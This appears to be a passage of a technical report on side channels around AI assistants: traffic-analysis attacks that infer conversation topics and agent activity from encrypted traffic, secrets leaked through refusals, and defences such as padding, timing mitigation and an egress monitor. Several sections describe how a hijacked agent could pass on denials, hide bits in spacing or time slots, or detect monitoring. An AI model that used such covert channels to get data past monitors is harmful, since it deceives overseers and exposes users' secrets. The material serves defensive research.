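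In NetEcho, an attack that Zhang, Wu and colleagues published in October 2025, the attacker tries to recover both sides of a conversation. The attacker first asks thousands of questions in the same application the victim uses and records the traffic for each. The researchers give a curious co-worker as an example of an attacker. Cara would fit this example because she uses the assistant and works on the same network as Ana.

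When the attacker later records Ana's traffic, NetEcho finds the stored conversations with the most similar traffic. A language model on the attacker's machine then writes a reply on the same subject, using only tokens whose lengths fit the recording. A second model uses this reply and the stored examples to guess what Ana asked. NetEcho sends the guesses to the application, compares the resulting traffic with Ana's and repeats the process up to three times.

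Zhang, Wu and colleagues sorted existing services into seven kinds of deployment and attacked one example of each of six kinds. The seventh was chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves, where an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. The questions came from a medical and a legal collection, each covering ten topics, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

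The first two columns of figures in the table show how often a classifier identified the topic. The last two show how closely the reconstructed reply matched the original character by character, on a scale from 0 to 1. The stored replies that NetEcho started from already had an average similarity of 0.32 for medicine and 0.42 for law.

| Service | Topic, medical (%) | Topic, legal (%) | Reply text, medical | Reply text, legal |
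|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | 98.2 | 92.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek API | 93.7 | 88.7 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o API | 73.0 | 80.7 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Separate chatbot built on GPT | 92.0 | 89.2 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Self-hosted chatbot (Qwen3-32B) | 91.6 | 89.6 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Self-hosted API (Qwen3-32B) | 87.4 | 85.6 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The results for legal replies are impressive, especially for the chatbots, but legal clauses contain a lot of standard wording that a language model can fill in. For medical replies, five of the six services scored below 0.5.

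The paper's headline success rate, an average of 95%, is less informative than these figures. Zhang, Wu and colleagues counted a reconstruction as a success if its average similarity to the original was above 50%. Before any reconstruction, the stored conversations averaged 69% similarity for medicine and 52% for law across the paper's three measures. Medical questions were particularly easy to match because they all followed a similar template. An attacker who only retrieved a stored example would often pass the same test.

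An application built on another company's model can undo that company's protection, as the two GPT rows show. OpenAI's API grouped tokens, which made the topic harder to identify. The separate chatbot received these groups but sent the tokens to its own users one at a time, so an observer on the users' side saw every token's length. The provider's padding is also lost when an application resends the text, so Ana's office would need to protect the assistant's connections to both its users and the model.

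### What tool calls add to the pattern

An agent's traffic also shows the order and duration of its work. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and specialised agents. When an agent searched the web, its traffic came in two bursts, one for the search and one for the summary. When an agent generated an image, a text description came first, then a wait, then a large transfer. Conversations without tools produced a fairly even flow.

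AgentPrint classified five kinds of agent behaviour from encrypted traffic with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified, with an F1 score of 0.866, which of 50 agents a person was using. When the traffic could also come from agents that AgentPrint had not seen in training, the median score per agent stayed above 0.80.

The agents a person uses can reveal something about their occupation, since a doctor is more likely than an engineer to consult a diagnostic agent. Zhang, Deng and colleagues grouped occupations into 12 categories and used AgentPrint to predict the three most likely for each user. The correct category was among the three 73.9% of the time for simulated users from occupations in which language models are most useful, 58.9% across all 923 occupations in their data, and 69.1% for 49 real participants. Picking three categories at random would succeed 25% of the time, so the signal is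 real but imprecise. It gets stronger as the observer sees a person use more agents.

AgentPrint observes the connection between a user and an agent. An observer could see more by watching the connection between the agent's program and its model. After each tool call, the program sends the result to the model, so the size of the next request reflects the size of what the agent just read. The number of requests shows how many steps the task took.

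In Ana's office, Cara might ask the assistant how many desks to book while somebody monitors this connection. If her team is closing, the assistant reads two more documents before it answers, and the observer sees two extra exchanges, each about the size of one of those documents. A defence inside the agent system could make all replies to Cara equally long and equally slow, but it would not change this traffic.

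Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied the traffic between agents and their models in teams of two to five agents. The teams worked on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, fixing software bugs, clinical reasoning and analysing contracts. The observer saw all of this traffic but not the agents' messages to each other. The observer identified the kind of task about 85% of the time when the agents all communicated directly with each other and 86% when they worked through a central planner, compared with 10% for random guessing. The most informative feature was the amount of data the agents sent to the model in a burst, which fits the idea that requests reveal what an agent has read.

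An observer who saw only one agent was right 66.5% of the time with directly connected agents and 78% with a central planner. Pouryousef and colleagues then removed every feature based on packet size or data volume, leaving features such as timing, pauses and the direction of traffic. Accuracy fell to 54% and 58.7%, still more than five times the rate for guessing. Making every packet the same size would therefore leave much of the pattern of an agent's work visible.

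The benchmark also contains 60,000 ordinary exchanges with ten language models, covering 60 prompts in six categories. From a model's reply alone, a classifier identified the category of a prompt it had never seen 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It identified the model about 96% of the time. Knowing the model helps an attacker choose which service to imitate when collecting examples for an attack like NetEcho.

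(The paper's abstract gives higher figures than its results sections, 76.7% for prompt categories and up to 90.7% for tasks, without explaining the difference. It also counts 2,838 multi-agent runs, while the description of the method says that the researchers kept 3,970.)

### How well would this work on real traffic?

All of these tests make the observer's job easier than it would usually be. Pouryousef and colleagues ran their models on their own server and recorded the agents' traffic inside the same machine, so it never crossed the internet. They gave the classifier the start and end of each task, and every task belonged to one of the ten kinds it was trained on. A real observer would first have to separate each task's traffic from that of other tasks, software updates, video calls and other people's agents.

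The observer must also train on examples that resemble the target. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier on agents that worked through a central planner and tested it on agents that communicated directly, or the reverse, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Zhang, Deng and colleagues designed their prompts to trigger each agent's special functions. An email-writing agent may not use those functions to answer a casual health question, and its traffic would then resemble other agents' traffic.

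Ordinary network noise offers less protection. Zhang, Wu and colleagues collected data from DeepSeek and OpenAI over real connections, then simulated additional packet loss and reordering. With the DeepSeek chatbot, the attacker still identified 97.6% of medical topics when each kind of disturbance affected 10% of packets. With the GPT-based chatbot, accuracy was 95% at a rate of 5% but fell to 16% at 10%, a level of disruption few people would tolerate.

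They also increased the number of legal topics from 10 to 100 and made some topics much more common than others. A classifier still identified 92% of topics for the GPT-based chatbot and 80% for the API. This required about 80,000 example conversations, which cost $1,000 to collect. The attacks would probably work best for an observer who already knows which application the target uses and what the target is likely to discuss.

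More data would also help the observer. In *Whisper Leak*, the attack on GPT-4o kept improving as the researchers added training examples. *Whisper Leak* tested only single questions, and a long conversation, or several from the same person, would provide more evidence. Cara could likewise become more confident by asking several questions, but an eavesdropper has to wait for the victim to ask them. A passive eavesdropper also can't shape the agent's choices the way the website in the SNOOP attack does by offering links.

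### Padding, batching and decoy packets

The Microsoft researchers tested three ways to disguise a streamed reply. Random padding adds text of random length to each packet. Batching sends several tokens together. Packet injection adds decoy packets at random times. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, which was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Remedy | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Cost |
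|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5 | 92.9 | Extra data in each packet |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2 | 94.8 | Text appears in larger steps |
| Packet injection | 98.1 | 93.3 | Typically two to three times the traffic |

The padding result comes from real traffic with padding switched on and off, while the researchers simulated the other two remedies on recorded traffic.

An attack score of 93% may not be enough to find rare conversations. In the main test, the attack scored 93.4% against Microsoft's version of GPT-4o-mini without padding. An observer trying to catch a tenth of the rare target conversations would then have had a projected precision of 2.3%, or more than 40 false alarms for each correct hit. The researchers judged that padding probably reduces the risk below a practical level for the attacks they knew of, though better attacks could change this.

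The remedies worked better on some other models. Packet injection lowered the attack's score on xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72% when the attacker used only packet sizes. In simulation, batching removed most of the risk for most models. But Alibaba's models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time in live traffic, and the attack still scored 99% on them.

Whether padding is enough depends on what timing reveals. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues simulated padding, the attack's accuracy fell to that of an attacker who knew only how many tokens arrived together. This was about 11% on medical topics for GPT-4o, close to guessing, but 73% for DeepSeek's chatbot, because DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once and the size of each group depends on the text. A provider that generates several tokens at once therefore needs to disguise the size of the groups as well as the lengths of the tokens.

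Adding a few decoy packets made little difference in the tests. Accuracy for the DeepSeek API on legal topics was still 94% when decoys equalled 20% of the real packets, but fell to 24% at 50%. Accuracy for the GPT-based chatbot was still 90% at 50%, and fell to 39% only when there were as many decoys as real packets.

Random variation in the model's wording is not a dependable defence either. In *Whisper Leak*, changing how randomly GPT-4o chose its words had no statistically significant effect on the attack. Pouryousef and colleagues found that similar changes, or rewording the prompts, made it harder to identify which model had replied. Rewording cut their classifier's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. But they had trained it on unaltered prompts, and an attacker who knew about the rewording could train on reworded ones.

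The strongest protection is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate for a fixed time, so that the observer sees the same thing whatever the reply says. This wastes capacity when there is little to send and causes delays when there is a lot. Another option, which uses less bandwidth, is to stop streaming and send each reply in one piece. The observer then sees one size and one delay instead of hundreds, and the service can round the size up to one of a few standard lengths. The user has to wait for the full reply, which matters to someone watching a screen but much less to a program that has to run a recipient check on the complete message anyway.

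### What providers had deployed by late 2025

After the 2024 attack on token lengths, the network company Cloudflare began adding random padding to the replies of its AI services. The Microsoft researchers started warning providers about their own attack in June 2025. According to *Whisper Leak*, OpenAI and xAI had responded with fixes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft, for models hosted on its Azure cloud service, by October. OpenAI and Microsoft both added a field of random length to streamed replies. Other providers declined to act or had not responded by November. The researchers collected all their main results before these fixes, so the scores for those companies' models are for unprotected services.

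Zhang, Wu and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that, as far as they knew, only Cloudflare explicitly claimed to pad its API traffic, but *Whisper Leak* cites a change to OpenAI's own programming library as evidence that OpenAI had started padding too. The two teams may have examined the services at different times. An office that relies on padding can check for it by recording its own encrypted traffic and seeing whether the same reply produces different packet sizes each time. It should record the connection that reaches its users, because the application may remove the padding before passing the reply on.

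## Can a blocked message or a refusal leak information?

A blocked message or a refusal leaks information if the decision behind it depends on something the observer doesn't already know. When the assistant refused to discuss Cara's team, it revealed the closure, because it had answered the same question from Ben.

### Blocks that depend on a secret

A block is content-independent if it depends only on facts the observer already knows, such as who is in a channel or what they have asked for. It is content-dependent if it depends on what a restricted file says, whether the file exists, or whether the agent chose to open it.

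The recipient check only compares lists of people, but its result can still depend on what the files say, because the reader set depends on which files the agent has opened. Suppose the assistant answers questions about desks by first searching an index of planning documents, and the index links the closure file only to teams that will close. When Ben asks in the channel about his team, the assistant opens nothing restricted and the answer goes through. When Cara asks about hers, the assistant opens the closure file, the reader set shrinks to {Ana, Ben}, and the program blocks the reply. Cara can tell that the assistant found something about her team that she isn't allowed to read.

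Permissions can reveal a secret in the same way. If Ana restricts a team's planning note only when the team is about to close, anyone who finds a note locked can guess that the team is closing. She can prevent this by restricting every team's note. The assistant would also have to open the closure file for every question about desks, or for none.

Content-dependent blocks reveal much more when the observer can choose the questions. Suppose the assistant can enter colleagues for staff benefits that have a salary limit. Ben types in the limit, and the program blocks the entry exactly when Cara's salary exceeds it. Ben isn't allowed to see her salary and knows only that it is between $0 and $102,400. It is in fact $68,030. If he always picks the middle of the remaining range, his requests go like this:

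| Request | Limit Ben enters | Result | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $51,200 | Blocked | $51,200 to $102,400 |
| 2 | $76,800 | Goes through | $51,200 to $76,800 |
| 3 | $64,000 | Blocked | $64,000 to $76,800 |
| 4 | $70,400 | Goes through | $64,000 to $70,400 |
| 10 | $68,100 | Goes through | $68,000 to $68,100 |

Each request halves the range, so after n requests its width is 102,400 / 2ⁿ dollars. Ten requests narrow the range to $100, and seven more would give Ben the salary to within a dollar. The program never sends him a salary or any text computed from one.

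Six of the ten requests went through, and Ben learned as much from each of them as from a blocked one. So a defence that deals only with denials misses part of the leak.

### Refusing without looking at the answer

Designers of statistical databases faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the total salary of a department, but must not reveal any one person's figure. Several harmless answers can together reveal such a figure, so a program called an auditor refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would do so.

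A refusal can itself reveal salaries if the auditor follows an obvious design, which is to work out the true answer and refuse if it would reveal anybody's salary. Suppose a user learns that three employees earn $150,000 in total and then asks for the highest of the three salaries. If the answer is $50,000, all three must earn that, so the auditor refuses. If it is higher, the user can't tell who earns it, so the auditor answers. The user can therefore infer from a refusal that each employee earns $50,000.

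In the 2005 paper *Simulatable Auditing*, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a rule that prevents refusals from leaking information. When deciding whether to answer a question, the auditor may use that question, the earlier questions and the answers it has already given, but not the stored data or the new answer. The user has the same information and could work out the decision without asking, which is why the paper calls such an auditor simulatable and why its refusals reveal nothing new.

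However, the auditor has to refuse more often. Because it can't look at the true answer, it must refuse whenever any possible answer would reveal somebody's salary. After giving the total of $150,000, it must always refuse to give the highest salary, even though the true answer would reveal somebody's salary only if all three were equal. In Ben's case, the program couldn't use Cara's salary to decide which entries to block, so it would have to block every entry he makes for her.

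Shim and colleagues ran a test that gives a rough idea of this tradeoff for agents. They replaced the separate model that checks FlowSeal's outgoing text with a fixed answer, so the decision no longer depended on the text or the records. When the answer was always "blocked", the attack through a shared page extracted only 1.3% of the sensitive items, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks, down from 72.4% normally. When it was always "safe", the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks and leaked 24.9% of the items.

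The drop to zero exaggerates the loss, because no recipients in the test had prior approval and the data owners ignored every request for consent, so the agent could not write to anybody. An office with a list of approved recipients would lose less. An office would also lose less if its rule covered only certain subjects, provided that the program identified the subject from the question and not from the files' contents.

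### How an agent can pass on a denial

A refusal can leak information through the agent itself, because the program usually reports a refused tool call to the model. A hijacked agent can then send what it inferred from the refusal to someone else. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes this as a way to get information past defences that track data.

In Chinaei's example, a planted instruction tells an agent to read /etc/shadow, the file in which many Unix systems store scrambled passwords. The program denies the request, and the instruction then tells the agent to send an email saying that the file exists. Systems like FIDES label the data that tools return, but a denied call returns no data, so the email has no label that would lead the program to block it.

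The agent could also try many files and report which requests the program denied, showing the attacker what the office protects. Or it could first use a harmless tool, such as a calculator, to turn the denial into a number, so that the outgoing message doesn't resemble the blocked request. A block may also reveal to the agent that it is being monitored. Chinaei cites work by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio in which agents inferred hidden monitoring from blocking alone.

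The password file is a weaker example than it seems, because Chinaei's own monitor, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), would deny the request whether or not the file existed. ARM compares the requested path with a list of sensitive patterns and denies any match before the request reaches the file system, so the denial reveals only that the path is on the list. It would reveal more if the program first looked for the file and returned different errors for "missing" and "forbidden", much as the Unix error in Gligor's example revealed whether a directory was empty.

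ARM defends against this by treating a denial as an event that can influence what follows. It keeps a graph of the session's tool calls, the data they returned and the calls that ARM denied. After each denial, it adds a link from the denied call to the next tool call. Before it permits any call, it traces the links backwards from that call and blocks it if they lead to a denial. ARM has no access to the model's reasoning, so it assumes that every denial influenced the next call.

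Chinaei tested ARM on three scripted attacks and compared it with a version with only a simple check of the session's history. ARM stopped all three and the simple version stopped none. Each check took less than a millisecond. However, only the password attack involved a denial. In another attack, a payment instruction from an untrusted email passed through a formatting tool before the agent sent it on. In the third, the name in a contact record was genuine, but an attacker had supplied the email address.

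The results show that ARM's graph represents connections that the simple check misses. Chinaei didn't test FIDES, so whether ARM would beat it is unknown. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so the results also don't measure how often a real agent would try to pass on a denial.

### What happens when the next call is honest?

Honest agents also act after a denial. Suppose Ana's assistant drafts a summary of next quarter's plans and the program blocks it because Cara is in the channel. The sensible next step is to ask Ana privately what to do. Under ARM's rule, the program would block that message too, as a suspected attempt to pass on the denial. It would also block a corrected version of the summary. FIDES and FlowSeal encourage follow-ups like these.

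Chinaei acknowledges that the rule will produce false alarms but doesn't say how often. The published algorithm may make the problem worse. Read literally, it records the blocked follow-up as another denial, links that denial to the next call, and blocks that call too. On that reading, one false alarm would stop the assistant's work for the rest of the session.

If ARM instead ignored these automatic blocks when adding links, it would link each denial to only one call. A hijacked agent could then wait and use a later call to pass on what it had learned from the denial, and Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can miss delayed influence. Linking more calls to each denial would catch some of these cases, but it would also block more legitimate work. Even then, an agent with long-term memory could wait for its next session, because ARM's graph covers only one session.

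The rule has another gap because ARM adds links only after denials, although permitted requests can be just as informative. Suppose a hijacked agent makes a request that the program permits or denies depending on a secret, and then tries to send an outsider an empty message. ARM blocks the message if the request was denied and lets it through otherwise. ARM's block therefore helps leak the secret, because the outsider learns it from whether the message arrives.

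To close this gap, the program would have to treat permitted and denied requests alike. It could label the result of each request with the reader set of the data that determined it, and apply that label to the agent's later decisions. The same remedy applies to other implicit flows, and it restricts the agent in the same way.

### When the model itself refuses

A model can also refuse without an outside program triggering the refusal, and its wording may vary with the secret. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was one of the 50 models that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues never persuaded to state the secret code, but its behaviour might still give an attacker clues to the code. A model can therefore pass a test of whether it will print a secret and still reveal something about the secret in how it responds.

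This is a single observation, and the researchers say they didn't study such behaviour systematically. They also looked for it in 342 conversations with 12 models, using methods that included comparing refusals and having models repeat short fragments, but they obtained no complete code this way. This doesn't rule out smaller leaks, because they counted only exact copies of the whole code.

Small leaks matter if an attacker can combine them. The code had 16 characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter, so there are about 4.8 × 10²⁸ possible codes. Guessing the code would be infeasible if a model's refusal changed only when the whole guess was right. But if the refusal changed whenever one more character was right, an attacker would need at most 62 guesses per character, or 992 in all.

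A refusal can also disclose who has access. Fan and colleagues give the models in Harness-MU examples of wording to avoid. Saying that only a certain colleague can open a file reveals that colleague's permissions, and saying that the user isn't on the authorised list reveals that there is a list. The model should instead say that it can't share the information and offer other help.

Harness-MU's code does not follow this advice. When its final check catches a leaking reply, it substitutes a fixed refusal that includes the sentence "You don't appear to be on the authorized list for this resource." From this, the user learns that the resource exists and that other people have access to it.

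The fixed refusal also differs from the ones the model writes, and a user who notices can learn from it, because it appears only when the model's draft contained a protected string. If Cara suggests a project's code name and the model repeats it while declining to comment, the check will replace the reply only if her guess was right. The final check intervened in about a third of cases with DeepSeek and about 3% with GPT, so users in the DeepSeek tests would have seen the fixed wording often. To remove the difference, the program would have to replace every refusal with the same sentence, even when the model's own wording was acceptable.

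### How much should the user be told?

An honest user who gets a refusal wants to know what went wrong and how to fix it, but each detail the program gives could reveal something about the secret. A uniform denial uses the same words whether a file is missing, the user lacks permission or the message failed a check. This hides the reason for a refusal but not the refusal itself, so it wouldn't have stopped Ben, who only needed to know whether each entry went through.

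Identical error messages confuse honest users. If Cara mistypes a file name, she gets the same answer as if she weren't allowed to read the file, so she doesn't know whether to check her spelling or ask for access. The program can help by always including a reference number and the same advice, such as to contact Ana. ARM logs the reason for every decision, so in a system like this Ana could look up the number and tell Cara about the typing mistake. The log would need its own access restrictions, because it records what the agent tried to do.

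Agents also need to know how to respond to a block. Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal without the instructions and error messages that tell the agent what to do when FlowSeal blocks a message. Leakage from the shared-page attack rose from 0.5% to 8.8%, even though FlowSeal still checked every message. They suggest that the guidance helps the agent make better privacy decisions and find the approved way to share data. A denial can include such guidance without revealing the reason for the block, as long as the guidance is always the same.

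Silently dropping a message reveals less than sending a denial when the recipient isn't expecting anything. If Cara doesn't know that the assistant was going to post a summary, she won't notice that it is missing. But if she has asked a question, silence reveals as much as a refusal, and she may ask again because she thinks the system is broken. A silent drop can harm the sender even more. If the program also hides the block from the agent, the assistant will wrongly tell Ana that it has posted the kitchen notice, and the team will discover the error on Friday.

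The program could instead send the explanation only to someone with permission to read it. Ana would learn from a private notice that the closure file had caused the block, while the channel would show nothing or a standard denial. She could then correct the blocked message or send Cara an answer herself. The notice must pass its own recipient check, because the reason for the block may be as sensitive as the blocked message.

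With this approach, Cara has to wait for Ana, and Ana's decision can leak the secret. Suppose Ana approves replies reassuring the teams that are staying but holds back the reply to Cara. Her colleagues can draw the same conclusion from her refusal as they would from the program's. To avoid this, she would have to decide in advance how to answer every team and give those answers whatever the file contains.

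A legitimate request can also fail because the agent doesn't ask the owner for consent, even though the owner would have given it. In another test, Shim and colleagues had people make legitimate requests for sensitive records and set the owners to agree whenever the agent asked. With FlowSeal, only 32.7% of the records reached the person who needed them, compared with 61% to 85.6% under four other defences. The agent asked for consent an average of 0.71 times per run with FlowSeal and about once with the others. Shim and colleagues attribute the lower delivery rate to this caution about asking.

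Limits on repeated requests slow down someone like Ben, but only if they are low. A limit of five would leave him with a range of $3,200 instead of $100. ARM stops an agent from using any one tool more than 100 times in a session, which Chinaei intended for agents that get out of control. That limit is too high to stop Ben, who needs only ten requests. The program must also count all requests that depend on Cara's salary, across sessions and users, or Ben could start again the next day or share the work with a colleague.

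A shared limit can block people with a good reason to ask. A payroll officer checking Cara's eligibility for several benefits might reach the limit in one morning, or might find that Ben has already used it up. The office could exempt people who are allowed to read the salary, since they would learn nothing from a block that they couldn't look up.

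## Can formatting, length and timing be made uniform before output leaves?

A program can easily remove most hidden differences in formatting, and it can hide length and timing if users accept padding and delays. But it cannot remove what the choice of facts reveals without changing the message's meaning. Like the recipient check, these steps run outside the model, and they apply to messages that have passed that check.

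### Text that reads the same

Two messages can look identical on Cara's screen and still differ in the characters that her computer stores. Metere's system is an egress monitor, a program that inspects everything an agent sends out. Metere lists several ways in which such messages can differ:

- They may contain invisible characters, which take up no space on the screen.
- They may use look-alike letters, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters that both appear as "o".
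- They may vary in spacing or repeated punctuation, which readers can see but usually ignore.
- In structured data, they may list the same named fields in a different order.

A hijacked agent can signal by choosing among different versions of a message. If each of the 20 gaps between words can hold one space or two, there are 2²⁰ versions, about a million, and the choice among them can carry 20 bits.

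Canonicalisation rewrites every message into a standard form. A program deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones, reduces each run of spaces to a single space and sorts named fields. All million versions then become the same text, so choosing between them conveys log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This works even if nobody has detected a signal or knows the code, which is an advantage because, as Metere points out, researchers have found ways to hide data in text that no statistical test can detect.

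The standard form has to suit the text. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep some letters apart, and some emoji need another one to join their parts. Metere considers it harmless to delete invisible characters because they have no legitimate use in an agent's messages, which is true of most English prose. Replacing Cyrillic letters would garble a Russian message, and removing repeated spaces would break Python programs, which depend on indentation. A program can safely sort named fields, but not the steps of a recipe.

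Honest agents have little reason to vary invisible characters, so removing them mainly hinders hijacked agents. An honest agent is more likely to reveal something through visible layout, such as by sending Cara a single sentence if her team is staying and a bulleted list if the team is closing. The program could turn every reply into plain paragraphs, but long lists would then be harder to read.

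### Padding to a few standard lengths

If a message can have any length from 1 to 4,096 characters, its length can carry up to log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. If the program pads each message to the next of five sizes (256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 characters), the limit falls to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A single size would reduce the limit to zero, but a 300-character reply would then take up 4,096 characters instead of 512.

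Ten padded messages can still carry 23 bits, and padding doesn't protect even a one-bit secret unless the likely replies end up the same size. Suppose the assistant's answer about desks is 60 characters long when Cara's team is staying and 480 when it is closing. The program pads these to 256 and 512 characters, so they are as easy to tell apart as before. Raising the minimum size to 512 would make them the same length.

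Padding hides length only from people who cannot see the text. Someone on the office network sees 512 characters' worth of encrypted data whether the reply is a short sentence or a long paragraph, but Cara can see the difference in her chat program. Hiding it from her requires replies of equal length, which means using a template or having the model write to a fixed length. The program must also add padding after canonicalisation, because canonicalisation deletes extra spaces.

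### Fixed slots and random delays

The program can hide when the assistant finishes its work by releasing messages only at fixed times, such as every ten minutes. A message finished at a random moment then waits five minutes on average. Observers can see when it was released, but not when in the preceding ten minutes it was finished.

This kind of rounding can still reveal the secret. Suppose the assistant needs 10 seconds to answer the desk question if Cara's team is staying and 70 seconds if it is closing. Both answers usually leave in the same slot. But if Cara asks 30 seconds before a slot, the quick answer leaves in that slot and the slow one in the next, so she can tell from the timing whether her team is closing. If she asks at random times, this happens once in ten questions. A fixed delay after each question works better for replies. If every answer leaves exactly two minutes after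 Cara asks, the timing is the same in both cases, and she also waits less.

A random delay of zero to ten minutes also averages five minutes, but it protects less than a fixed delay. Only a quick answer can arrive within 70 seconds of the question, and one quick answer in ten will. Only a slow answer can arrive after 610 seconds, and one slow answer in ten will. Each answer therefore has a 10% chance of letting Cara know for certain, and after 22 answers the chance is 90%.

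Other random delays would leak at different rates, but *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) reports that researchers have built timing channels that survive added noise. Metere uses random delay only as a low-overhead supplement to fixed pacing.

### Predicting how long a reply should take

A fixed delay has to cover the slowest reply, which is a problem for an agent whose tasks take anywhere from seconds to hours. As a compromise, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, proposed putting a mitigator around a program to delay its outputs, so that their timing carries only a limited amount of information. The designer can choose any limit, but a lower one makes the system slower. The mitigator can be designed without knowing how the program works, so the method can be applied to language models.

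In *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, Zhang, Askarov and Myers extended the method to services that answer requests. The mitigator predicts how long each reply will take. If a reply is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the predicted time, so the observer learns nothing from the delay. If a reply is late, the observer learns that the prediction failed, and the mitigator lengthens its later predictions, doubling them in one version.

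The doubling keeps the total leak small. Suppose the first prediction is one second and no reply ever takes more than 300. After nine failures the prediction is 512 seconds, so it cannot fail again. Each of the nine failures can happen at any one of M replies or not at all, which gives M + 1 possibilities per failure. The timing of all the replies therefore reveals at most about 9 × log₂(M + 1) bits. This is about 90 bits for 1,000 replies and about 150 for 100,000. If an observer could time each reply to the nearest second, 1,000 replies could reveal up to 8,200 bits.

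The full bound allows for different kinds of request:

log₂(M + 1) × ((R − 1)(l + 1) + log₂(T + 1) + 1)

Here R is the number of request types and T is the longest time a reply can take. The mitigator starts with separate predictions for each type, and l is the number of failures a type may have before its predictions depend on the failures of all types. With one type, the first term in the brackets disappears and the rest gives roughly the nine failures above.

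Separate predictions for each type of request keep slow requests from holding up quick ones, but each extra type raises the bound. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a web page that makes 49 requests to load. Compared with loading without the mitigator, the page took almost three times as long with two types and about 30% longer with seven. With seven types, the bound stayed below 850 bits for 100,000 requests, or less than a hundredth of a bit per request.

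A low average doesn't keep the closure secret, though. Suppose the mitigator predicts 16 seconds for questions about desks. If Cara's answer takes 70 seconds, the prediction fails and she learns the secret from that one reply. The bound allows this because it limits only the total. The office could start with a prediction of 128 seconds, long enough for either answer, but that amounts to a fixed delay. The request types must also depend only on what the observer already knows, such as the subject of a question. If they depended on which files the assistant had opened, the predictions would leak information.

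*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* raises two further objections. Real workloads are hard to predict, and the mitigator cannot distinguish sensitive variations from harmless ones, so it slows down both. These problems are likely to matter more for agents than for web pages.

### Filling the empty slots

When messages are delayed until fixed time slots, an observer can still see which slots are empty. With a slot every ten minutes, a hijacked agent can send one bit per slot by using or skipping it. That is 144 bits a day, enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key in less than 22 hours. Filler traffic prevents this by sending a dummy message in every slot that would otherwise be empty.

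*Towards Language-Based Mitigation of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Blaabjerg and Askarov, 2021) presents SELENE, a small programming language that uses filler more sparingly. A SELENE program sets a message's size and send time before the secret is known, and fills in the content later. In one example, a doctor schedules a message to a specialist clinic before a patient's test result arrives. The message contains a referral if the result is positive. Otherwise, the system sends dummy packets of the same size, so someone watching the encrypted traffic sees the same thing in both cases.

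Blaabjerg and Askarov argue that constant filler often uses too much bandwidth and causes too much delay. Programs in their language instead schedule traffic only when they might need it, but may not schedule new traffic at a point they reach only because of a secret. Blaabjerg and Askarov prove that programs obeying the language's rules leak no secrets through the presence, recipient, size or timing of their messages.

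The proof assumes that every calculation takes one unit of time, but timing on real computers is more complicated. Cock, Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of timing observations on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. They thought that formal analysis could not yet handle timing channels, and that engineers therefore had to measure them.

Filler also works only against people who cannot read it. The clinic knows whether it received a referral, and Cara can tell a meaningless post from a notice that the spring booking is on hold. To hide a decision from her, the assistant has to send her the same real message whatever it finds in the file. If it posts the trade fair agenda every Monday, for example, she can't infer anything about her team from the fact that the agenda was posted.

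### One monitor with ten stages

Metere's monitor combines several of these methods. All outgoing text passes through a single point, where each stage can let a message through, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. If an active stage crashes, the monitor cancels the message. The table's last column shows what each stage did under the default setting in Metere's tests.

| Stage | What it does | By default |
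|---|---|---|
| Canonicaliser | Rewrites text into a standard form | Active |
| Taint tracker | Blocks passwords, keys and values marked as sensitive | Active |
| Entropy scanner | Estimates how many hidden bits a message could carry | Logs only |
| Replay sentinel | Flags repeats of a message with only cosmetic changes | Logs only |
| Noise injector | Standardises spacing and punctuation | Logs only |
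| Semantic scrambler | Standardises synonyms, contractions and active or passive voice | Logs only |
| Language-model scrambler | Has a model rephrase the whole message | Logs only |
| Timing scrambler | Adds a random delay | Logs only |
| Behavioural limits | Limits the rate and volume of messages and paces their release | Logs only |
| Cover traffic | Sends filler | Off |

The default is conservative because the later stages can damage legitimate messages, such as a formatted table or a long block of code. Metere suggests that an office first log what these stages would have done, then switch them on for one destination at a time. The two scramblers that change wording are alternatives, so an office would use at most one.

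The monitor also keeps a budget of bits for each destination, which refills at a fixed rate. The entropy scanner deducts the number of bits that might be hidden in each message. For example, base64 is a common way to write binary data as text, and each of its characters can carry six bits, so a 100-character block uses 600 bits, or ten hours' allowance if an office allowed 60 bits an hour. Once the budget is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages to that destination.

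This gives the office some control over the total, which a limit on each message does not. But an accomplice who can read five channels gets five budgets. The scanner looks for text that resembles encoded or random data, so it may count very little against the budget when a signal is hidden in the choice of ordinary words. It is also designed to overestimate, so a harmless attachment or a long reference number can use up the budget.

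### What "zero residual" means in the tests

For each kind of channel, Metere wrote an encoder that hides random bits in a message and a decoder that tries to read them after the monitor has processed it. He ran 20 trials for each channel under each setting. He scored them by mutual information, minus a correction for small samples:

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

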